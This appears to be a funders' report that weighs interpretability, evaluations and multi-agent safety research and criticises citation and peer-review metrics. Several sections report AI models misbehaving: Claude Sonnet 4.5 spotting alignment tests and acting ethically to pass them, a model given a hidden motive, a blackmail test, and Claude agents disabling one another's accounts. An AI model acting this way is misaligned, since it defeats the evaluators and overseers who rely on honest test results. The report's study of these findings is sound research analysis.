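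*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* followed a second meeting in May 2026 and added a fourth group, on making society more resilient to failures and misuse. It also lists the most urgent research for each of seven policy areas, most of which include some form of testing. Multi-agent work appears in two areas, as monitoring for coordinated attacks by groups of agents and as adversarial tests of agents working together. Interpretability is not among the urgent items, but the main report includes it as one way to verify that a system works as intended.

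In the 2026 edition, the case for funding evaluations rests partly on the weaknesses of existing tests. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, concluded that its tests of one Claude model could not give reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was, because the model's outputs so often stated that it was being tested. This is a stronger reason to fund better test methods than to fund running existing tests on more models.

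A list that more than 100 people can accept is useful for showing that a subject is respectable, but much less useful for choosing between subjects, because the easiest way to reach agreement is to include everyone's favorite. The drafters looked for broad consensus, so the list would tend to leave out disputes like the one over feature and circuit analysis.

These lists are also not fully independent of the people who use them. Staff of ARIA and Schmidt Sciences contributed to the 2025 edition, and Jaan Tallinn contributed to the 2026 edition. When funders cite the consensus to support their choices, that consensus may partly reflect their own views.

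### Rankings with other ingredients

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, did rank their subjects, and they included neglectedness. Fourteen experts rated 68 possible projects for importance, seven others estimated the effort each would take, and two researchers searched for existing work on each one. The formula was

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

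In an invented example, a project with an importance of 40 and an effort of 2 scores 20 if nobody has started on it, but only 4 if four groups already have. This scoring assumes that each group contributes an equal share, which approximates logarithmic returns. It also gives a small team the same weight as a national programme, provided both are large enough to count.

Accounting for effort and existing work changed the results greatly. Only two projects are among both the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective: sharing information about security incidents, and managing the risks of AI agents. A national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies ranked first for importance but was not among the ten most cost-effective. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many of the most important projects are also among the hardest to carry out.

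Gekker and colleagues also stretched the importance scale, so that a rating of 4 counted as 10 and a rating of 5 as 100. This lets a vital project stand out, which the promise score can't do, but it also gives single opinions more influence over the average. If all 14 experts rate a project 4 and one of them changes to 5, its average importance rises by 64%, compared with less than 2% on the ordinary five-point scale.

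The ranking covers security, not AI safety as a whole, so it can't be used to choose between the three areas. The entry closest to evaluations, a set of standards for expert attacks on AI systems, ranks second for cost-effectiveness. Irregular, which helped design the study, sells that kind of testing. The paper discloses this, and RAND, the research organisation that co-wrote it, had independent reviewers check the method for bias.

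The largest of these exercises ranks risks rather than research areas. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged how severe 24 kinds of AI risk could become within five years. They put dangerous capabilities first, followed by competitive pressures, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The full study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), states that it does not assess tractability. Someone who agrees that dangerous capabilities are the gravest risk might still doubt that spending another $10 million on tests would reduce it much.

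## How well do citations and conference acceptances measure quality?

Conference acceptances and citations are the easiest results to count after a grant ends, but both are poor guides to a single grant's quality. In two experiments at NeurIPS, two committees reviewed the same papers, and each rejected about half of those the other accepted. Citation totals depend heavily on a research area's size and citation habits.

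### What "quality" could mean

Suppose a grant pays for a probe meant to detect when a model is lying. The work is *correct* if the probe does detect lies, and *original* if nobody had done it before. It is *relevant to serious harm* if the probe would work on a model that could do great damage. It is *used* if someone who builds or governs AI relies on it. A probe can have any of these qualities without the others, so a company might adopt one that doesn't work.

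Conference reviewers mostly look for the first two qualities. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that NeurIPS reviewers in 2014 had to consider technical soundness, clarity, originality and significance. Significance included whether others were likely to use the ideas, but no criterion covered the prevention of serious harm. Reviewers also rarely rerun experiments, so they can miss errors that don't show in the text.

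Citation counts measure use by other researchers. They leave out companies that adopt a method without publishing, and they include papers that cite a result only to criticise it. They are also a weak sign of correctness. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared papers from psychology, economics and general science journals that large replication projects had tested. The papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated. After a replication failed, only 12% of the papers that cited the original mentioned the failure.

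### Two committees, the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS programme in 2014, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
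| Papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

An acceptance still carries some information. In 2021, each paper had a 49% chance of being accepted by one committee if the other had accepted it, and a 15% chance if the other had rejected it. Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. If a narrow acceptance and a narrow rejection count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16%. But for 24 papers, the reviewers within each committee agreed with one another and the two committees reached opposite decisions.

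A funder who counts only the papers that a conference picks out for a talk or special mention gets an even noisier measure. The two committees in 2021 picked 29 and 25 papers for these honours, with only 3 in common. They flagged 23 and 22 papers for an ethics review, again with only 3 in common.

Luck has a large effect on how many papers from a single grant are accepted. A group that submits ten papers, each with a 25% chance of acceptance, will get four or more acceptances about 22% of the time and one or none about 24% of the time. A funder could easily see four acceptances from one such group and one from another, and conclude that the first does better work.

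Luck affects the number of papers accepted in a whole area less than it affects whether any one paper is accepted. If NeurIPS reran its reviews, about half of the multi-agent papers in the conference tracker might be replaced by others, but their number would probably stay about the same.

### Has reviewing become less reliable?

The NeurIPS experiments are still the only direct measurements of committee disagreement at a large machine learning conference. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates disagreement at ICLR from public scores by simulating two committees for each paper. The estimates for 2017 to 2025 range from 20% to 25%, with no robust trend. They may be somewhat low. For the 2021 NeurIPS papers, excluding withdrawn ones, the same method predicted 21.9% disagreement with four reviewers per paper, while the real committees disagreed on 26.6%.

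Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, conclude that acceptance has become a less reliable sign of a paper's quality. They fitted a model to five years of scores that ICLR reviewers gave before any discussion, then simulated a conference that accepts the top 32% of papers. In the simulation, a second set of reviewers would have accepted 56% of the accepted papers in 2023 and 47% in 2027. The chance of rejecting a paper from the best tenth rose from 13% to 25% over the same period.

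At least up to 2025, reviewers disagreed about each paper roughly as much as before, so they had not become more careless. But fewer papers stood out, and more scored near the cutoff. In 2027 ICLR also had fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale. In the model, these changes account for most of that year's decline.

The two studies are compatible because Huang used final scores, and Arbuzov and colleagues found no trend in those either. Reviewers often change their scores after reading the authors' reply and one another's comments, usually raising a low one, so the scores end up closer together. That doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In the 2021 experiment, discussion raised the correlation between the two committees' scores only from 0.575 to 0.586.

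"Best" in this model means what many independent reviewers would agree on. Those reviewers could all be wrong, and using AI to make reviews more consistent has the same problem. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models disagreed with each other less than the human NeurIPS committees did. But as Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that both chose papers by the length of their reference lists would also agree.

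Counts of accepted papers are also hard to compare between areas because acceptance rates differ. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, studied 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. Acceptance rates ranged from 18% for papers on recognition to 46% for papers on radiance fields, a way of representing 3D scenes.

Better submissions could explain part of that difference. But even among 2026 papers with an average score of about 5, acceptance rates typically differed by 6 percentage points between two topics. Xu and colleagues don't conclude that this is unfair, since the people who make final decisions may know things that aren't reflected in the scores.

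### Do high scores predict citations?

Cortes and Lawrence looked up the 2014 papers seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere, and found a correlation of 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones.

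*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) suggests another explanation for the result on accepted papers. Almost all of them had high scores, and correlations are hard to see in such a narrow range. This is a fair objection, but other ratings of the same papers correlated better with citations. The correlation was 0.16 for reviewers' guesses about a paper's impact and 0.25 for their confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that the confidence ratings partly reflect how clearly the paper was written.

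Comparing reviewers' judgments with citation counts tests one imperfect measure against another. A low correlation could mean that reviewers misjudged the papers, or that they valued rigour and citation counts don't reflect it.

### Why small areas get fewer citations

Citation rates differ greatly between fields. Diana Hicks, Paul Wouters and colleagues noted in the *Leiden Manifesto* (2015) that the top mathematics journals had impact factors of about 3, while those in cell biology had about 30. (A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations that its recent papers receive in a year.)

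Citation counts put a small area at a disadvantage partly because its researchers cite work from larger neighbouring fields. As an invented example, suppose every paper cites 40 others. An interpretability paper cites 20 from its own area, while a multi-agent paper cites 8 from its own and 32 from machine learning and economics. If each area publishes the same number of papers every year and nobody outside cites either one, interpretability papers will average 20 citations each and multi-agent papers 8, whatever their quality.

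An area's size also limits how many citations its best papers can get from within the area. A paper cited by every new paper in its area gains 40 citations a year if the area produces 40 papers a year, and 600 if it produces 600.

The usual remedy is *field normalisation*, which means dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year, so a score of 1 is average.

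| | Interpretability paper | Multi-agent paper |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 60 | 15 |
| Average in its field and year | 40 | 6 |
| Normalised score | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The multi-agent paper has a quarter of the citations but a higher score, which depends on the database having a separate field for multi-agent safety. If the database files the paper under machine learning, where the average is, say, 30 citations, its score drops from 2.5 to 0.5.

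Averages are also unreliable in small fields. In a field of 20 papers, one might have 400 citations, another 10 and the other 18 only 5 each. The average is 25, so the paper with 10 citations scores only 0.4. If the paper with 400 were counted in another field, the paper with 10 would score 1.9. The *Leiden Manifesto* therefore recommends percentiles, which put the paper with 10 in the top tenth of its field however many citations the leader has. But percentiles still depend on where the field's boundary lies, and they don't show whether a top-tenth paper in one field is worth more than one in another.

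### Rules for using indicators

The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment came out of a 2012 meeting of journal editors and publishers. Its main recommendation is not to use journal-based metrics such as the impact factor to judge individual articles or scientists, or to decide on hiring, promotion or funding. Its recommendations for funders are to state their criteria, give a paper's content more weight than where it appeared, and consider other outputs such as datasets, software and influence on policy. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, so the same reasoning applies to judging their work by NeurIPS acceptances.

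The *Leiden Manifesto* sets out ten principles and allows more use of metrics. Experts should judge the research, using indicators as support. Evaluators should measure a group against its own mission, adjust for differences between fields, let researchers check the data about themselves, and avoid false precision. Under these principles, a funder could use a normalised citation score to question an expert's opinion of a grant, but not to replace it.

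Expert opinion needs questioning, because reviewers can be influenced by who wrote a paper. In *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) had two sets of reviewers judge the same submissions to a computing conference. Only one set could see the authors' names, and those reviewers were more favourable to papers from famous authors, top universities and leading companies. The odds of a positive recommendation were about 1.6 times higher for famous authors and 2.1 times higher for leading companies. In safety research, that bias would favour a grantee who works with Anthropic over an unknown group with an equally good result.

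The evidence on how papers accepted because of reviewer bias fare later is weaker. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) describes a comparison of 28 economics journals. It found that journals whose reviewers knew the authors' names published more papers that later had little impact, but the journals may also have differed in other ways.

### What happens when a count earns money

If a funder rewards the number of papers, a group that has tested twelve models for deception can triple its count, without adding any knowledge, by publishing three papers on four models each instead of one on all twelve. EACL, a conference on language processing, now has a policy against "thinly sliced contributions". Rewarding paper counts can also draw people away from long projects and from reports for one company or government that will never appear at a conference.

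The *Leiden Manifesto* cites Australia as a warning. In the 1990s the Australian government funded university research largely by the number of papers, and by 2000 each refereed article was worth about A$800. Output rose, but the additional papers appeared in less-cited journals. However, *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* (van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström, 2017) reanalysed the case with data covering a longer period and concluded that quality had risen along with quantity. So researchers clearly respond to such a reward, but it isn't clear that their work always gets worse.

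### Papers have become cheap

AI has made the problem more urgent by reducing the work a paper takes. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in each of the last two years. For 2027 it limited each author to five and made every submission public under the authors' names. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without restrictions. The public list has 1,665 submissions.

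A limit of five doesn't affect people who submit one or two papers each. Submissions to the preprint site arXiv also kept rising after it introduced a limit. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. In October it began allowing each submitter only two new papers a month, but it still received about 42,000 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Many of the extra papers seem to come from additional authors. Contaldi (2026) found that the number of mathematics papers doubled within a year, and that growth in the number of distinct authors accounted for two thirds of the increase.

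Contaldi found a clear upward break in the growth of mathematics papers around March 2026, but none in arXiv's main AI category, where papers had already been increasing by 47% a year. The recent rise in AI safety papers therefore isn't good evidence that AI agents are writing them.

STOC's organisers say that AI tools let people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. This explanation matters more to funders than the totals do, because a correct result may no longer be good evidence that its authors could write another good paper.

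The computer science conference STOC asks for a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Its *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone. A funder could ask a grantee for the same kind of talk before renewing a grant.

Reviewers also have to check all these papers, and NeurIPS (2026) complained that authors who submit AI-generated text leave reviewers to verify it. ICLR limited most authors to 20 papers and new authors to one, but the number of papers it reviewed rose from 18,791 to 40,458. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the first round of reviews took 188 working years.

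### Other ways to judge a past grant

Replication is the most direct test of correctness. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies, 97 of which had originally reported a statistically significant result. Only 36% of the replications found one. A failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, because the second team may have changed something important or been unlucky.

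Much AI safety research is cheap to repeat when the authors share their code. For example, a funder could pay another team to repeat *Colosseum* on newer models for little more than the cost of that team's time. Studies of company data are much harder to replicate without the company's help.

**Paid expert review** can cover all four kinds of quality if the funder asks about each one separately. The Unjournal, a non-profit, already pays researchers to publish evaluations of other people's papers. The weak point is again agreement between reviewers. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018), 43 reviewers scored 25 applications, and scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different ones. However, all 25 had eventually won funding, so they may have differed little in quality.

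A funder can afford many more reviewers per item than a conference can. In the ICLR 2027 model, the average scores of two panels of three reviewers would correlate at 0.42. With ten reviewers on each panel, the correlation would rise to 0.70, according to the standard formula for averages. At $500 per review, ten reviews for each of 30 past grants would cost $150,000. More reviewers cancel out individual whims but not a bias they all share, so the funder should also choose reviewers from outside the grantee's circle and hide the grantee's name from them where possible.

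**Forecasts of results** show how much a study changed what people believed. The funder has to ask experts to predict the result before the grantee announces it, as the first NeurIPS experiment shows. Cortes had predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of papers and Lawrence had predicted 20%, while the median public forecast was around 30%. The true figure was close to all three, yet many people said afterwards that it surprised them.

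Forecasts can also help a funder decide what to replicate. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber and colleagues (2015) let researchers bet on the outcomes of 41 psychology replications. Market prices predicted the outcome correctly 71% of the time, compared with 58% for a survey of the same people. A study can still be worth running when its result can be forecast accurately, since a regulator may need a measured result where an expert would accept a guess.

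**Tracing use** means finding out whether anyone outside research adopted the method. The funder can look for the method in companies' safety reports, government tests and public code, and ask the people involved what they would have done without it. Open Philanthropy did something like this when it reported who was using its benchmarks.

For Britain's 2014 assessment of university research, universities wrote nearly 7,000 case studies of their research's effects outside academia. RAND Europe estimated the cost at about £55 million. Universities chose which cases to submit, so the case studies show that research can have such effects but not how often it does. A funder would learn more by tracing the effects of a random sample of its grants, including those that failed.

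Research use is easiest to trace in evaluations, because companies and governments often name the tests they run. A company may use an interpretability method in its internal tools without anyone outside knowing. The likely users of multi-agent safety research include marketplaces and regulators that have only begun to deal with large groups of agents, so if nobody has used a grant's results after two years, the work may just be early.

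## What have the three areas found, and what does that say about funding them?

In 2025, a leading interpretability team found that its field's most popular tool did worse than a much simpler one on a practical task. Evaluators have learned that a good test can stop working within months. Multi-agent researchers have found that AI agents can behave less safely in groups than alone. Each finding affects what the next grant could achieve, but none would appear in a count of researchers, papers or dollars.

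### A simpler tool did better

Interpretability researchers have put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into features. At any point, that activity is a list of thousands of numbers, each of which usually contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features by rebuilding the numbers as accurately as it can from only a few features at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will match one recognisable concept, such as the Russian language.

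*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, described a design that made this trade-off between accuracy and number of features less severe. NeurIPS accepted the paper, so it would count as progress in a tally of conference papers. But nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model to check the features against. Several of the same Google DeepMind researchers therefore tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task.

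In that 2025 study, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect users with harmful intentions. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings meant to trick a model into complying, and the test set used different jailbreaks from the training set. The researchers also added harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

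The researchers compared detectors that used sparse autoencoder features with a linear probe, which uses all the numbers. The probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single feature couldn't learn the training examples. One that used about 20 features learned them but did clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts, and training the sparse autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers had hoped for the opposite, because a detector with only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

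The features did help the team notice accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as brackets at the end. Removing those differences probably helped the probe too, which made the comparison slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks. Two members of the Google DeepMind team were co-authors, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), from a different group, used artificial data made from known features so that the answers could be checked. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Artificial data may differ from a real model's activity, but the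 result shows that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct data well without finding the right features.

Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders, and they moved their own basic research elsewhere. They still expect the tool to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion piece to the Kantamneni study, also considers it reasonable to pursue more ambitious versions. The evidence makes sparse autoencoders look less tractable and linear probes more so. Linear probes need little compute and also use a model's internals, so cutting all interpretability funding in response would cut funding for them too.

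### From full explanations to practical problems

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the Google DeepMind team then dropped its goal of completely reverse-engineering a model. The team now chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. It thinks it would have progressed much faster in 2024 if it had judged sparse autoencoders by such tasks.

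Their main example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers at Anthropic compared the model's internal activity on a single pair of prompts to find a pattern linked to recognising a test. When they subtracted that pattern while the model was running, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%.

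Changing a model's internal activity can have other effects, so test awareness may not have been hiding all of that 8%. The Google DeepMind team says ruling these out is a core difficulty. Even so, a company that had relied on the original result would have been badly misled.

The team prefers practical work partly because it wants research to be useful within about ten years, and it particularly values work that would be useful in two to five. A funder who can wait longer has more reason to support complete reverse engineering, which the team still considers one of several approaches worth trying. Respondents to the 2025 expert survey also favoured practical work, giving validating and applying interpretability methods far higher scores than analysing features and circuits.

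### How much should funders expect from interpretability?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks funders should expect much less from mechanistic interpretability. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing every molecule. They doubt that anyone could compress the terabytes of weights in an advanced model into an explanation short enough for a person to use, at least without losing the rare cases where accidents often happen.

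Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. Saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that matter to a model's decision, but a 2020 study found that some barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task. When they slightly changed the task's format, the explanation worked less well.

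The essay responds partly to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had argued for more interpretability research and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott would instead reduce spending on mechanistic work and study patterns across many neurons, a method called representation engineering. For instance, researchers can find a pattern linked to honesty and strengthen it.

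Hendrycks helped develop this method, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. The method examines a model's internals, which makes it interpretability in the broad sense. His argument is therefore mainly a reason to move money within interpretability. The Sonnet 4.5 result supports his argument, since Anthropic's researchers used a method of this kind.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) answers sceptics in general and doesn't mention Hendrycks. Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, wrote it for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic, which both have a stake in the field. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people designed the networks and can inspect everything in them, and biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. He also gives examples of interpretability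 improving models, including a 2013 method that led to a record-setting image classifier. Many people once dismissed neural networks as a dead end too.

Potts concedes that he had no clear safety success to show, which is the point that matters most for safety funders. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed from its outputs, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and instructions. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a huge amount of adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects the tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

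His examples of better models are a reason for companies to pay for interpretability, which weakens the case for a charitable grant. His argument about tests failing is more useful to a philanthropist. Later that year, Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 failed in the way he had predicted, and interpretability researchers helped.

### Turning a model's activity into text

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. The system has two parts, both copied from the model under study. One part turns the activity into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from that text alone. Training rewards them for an accurate reconstruction:

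score = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activity)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activity, and 1 is perfect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.6–0.8. The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries of text, which taught the system to write in sentences. To check whether the two parts had developed a private code, they also paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

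The researchers then looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had detected that it was being tested. They took 50 random points from each response and flagged the response if the description of any point referred to a test. In a comparison sample of 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged 2, both conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10, none of the model's responses mentioned being tested.

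A sample of 50 sessions is too small to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. The true rate could be as high as about 14%, so evaluations with rates only just above 5% are weak evidence. The higher rates in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) are more convincing. The method found signs of awareness in 16% of responses to a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test. The rate was below 1% in real conversations on Claude's website.

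Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked that the measurement moved in the right direction. It rose when they pushed the model's activity towards recognising a test and fell when they pushed it the other way. On all 11 evaluations they rewrote to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same. But on a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than the model had openly stated, because 50 points cover only a small part of a long response. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing tests, but they don't show how often the model knew it was being tested.

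Anthropic also tried the method on a model that its researchers had given a hidden motive. An AI auditor with natural language autoencoders found the motive 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for one that had only other tools. That is a large relative improvement, but the better auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The method also helped auditors that could search all of the model's training data. When they could search only the first part, which contained the documents describing the motive, ordinary text search worked well and the method added nothing.

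The descriptions that Anthropic's method produces sometimes include invented details, and the method costs too much to use for monitoring a model throughout its training. Anthropic also tested its own method on its own models. It has released the code and trained versions for several open models, so a funder could pay an outside group to repeat some of the work.

### How tests lose their value

An evaluation can stop being useful in several ways. A test becomes *saturated* when models score so high that they have little room to improve, and it can then no longer measure how capable the best models are. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities.

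Partly on the basis of evidence Anthropic had shared, METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. Saturation can therefore make an outside evaluator more dependent on the company it is evaluating. Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models can automate AI research have also saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

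Tests also lose value when the answers leak into a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI created in 2024 and abandoned in February 2026, consists of 500 real software problems with automatic checks of each solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of the flawed problems had checks that rejected correct solutions.

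That comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved all the rest would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%. The benchmark's problems also came from public code that many companies use for training. OpenAI probed three leading models, including ones from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce original solutions or exact details of some problems. A model could therefore gain a few points just by having seen more of the answers.

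OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the company's recommendation. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks had checks so weak that an incomplete solution could pass.

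These benchmarks measure coding rather than safety, but OpenAI uses such results when it decides how to release a model safely. OpenAI also says AI models now make it much easier to find flaws in a test, so evaluators can catch them sooner.

Funders should treat evaluations partly as a running cost, because tests stop working and need to be replaced. In the invented example used earlier for logarithmic returns, evaluations had received $50 million and the next $1 million would do 0.72 units of good. If $25 million of the earlier funding had paid for tests that no longer work, only the other $25 million would count as existing resources, and the marginal return would double to 1.44 units. But new tests will stop working too. If they last half as long as the calculation assumed, and so do half as much good, the return would fall back to 0.72 units.

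### What an outside review can establish

The final weakness is test awareness, which spoiled the first tests of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. In the August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of that estimate in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and to the training meant to make its models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A low rating based on models' limited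 abilities may not last, because those abilities are growing.

The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much more access for a second review, published in November, which covered the risk that AI will automate AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

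In both cases, METR reached much the same conclusion as the company but was less confident in the company's reasons. An outside review can also lead a company to revise its report. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Funding independent reviews can therefore be worthwhile even if the reviewers agree with the company's overall rating, provided the company gives them enough access to check its reasons.

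### Safety scores that track general ability

Some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues gave each of dozens of models a single score based on standard ability tests, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed that score. Results on many of the benchmarks followed it closely, including those on a widely used test of truthfulness. A company could therefore build a more capable model, do nothing in particular to make it safer, and still report progress on safety.

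A better score on such a benchmark can reflect a real improvement, since a model that knows more will repeat fewer common misconceptions. But companies will make models more capable anyway, so a grant to raise that score would probably make little difference. On tests of dangerous knowledge, by contrast, more capable models tend to get worse safety scores. Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers report how closely scores on a safety benchmark correlate with general ability and design new benchmarks that measure something else.

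Schmidt Sciences already asks for tests that measure what they claim to measure. The results for Sonnet 4.5 show why a low correlation with general ability isn't enough to establish this. A model can get a perfect score on an alignment test because it recognises the test, and its ability to do that may not closely follow general ability in every group of models.

### What agents do in groups

Hammond and colleagues' 2025 report on multi-agent risks is mostly a map of what could go wrong. Besides failures of coordination, conflict and collusion, it names seven factors that make such failures more likely:

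- agents have different information;
- small changes spread through a network;
- competition favours undesirable behaviour;
- agents' reactions to each other get out of control;
- agents cannot make believable promises;
- a group develops goals or abilities that its members lack;
- attackers exploit the links between agents.

In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues found more direct evidence for some of these concerns. They studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams made fewer checks and more often ignored a problem or passed it on. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and criticism from other agents did not reliably help.

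Companies can afford to adopt these remedies without a grant, and those that sell teams of agents have good reason to do so. The research that identified the remedies may still have needed outside money. It would also be worth testing whether they still work in longer projects, or when an agent is trying to cause harm.

In *Worse Together* (November 2026), Paliskara and colleagues simulated four settings where users shared limited resources. The group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. This suggests agents that serve their individual users faithfully can harm the group, as Hammond and colleagues had warned. But rival companies usually won't agree to share an agent, and giving one agent control of everyone's resources is also risky. The study is therefore a better argument for research on rules that separate agents can follow than for replacing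 them with a shared one.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes conflicts between AI agents working on the same software project. In one experiment, researchers asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a program, each in a different language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, the agents came to treat each other as opponents, and some disabled the others' accounts. The instructions made a conflict almost inevitable, so the experiment doesn't show how common such fights will be, but Anthropic based it on behaviour it had seen in real use.

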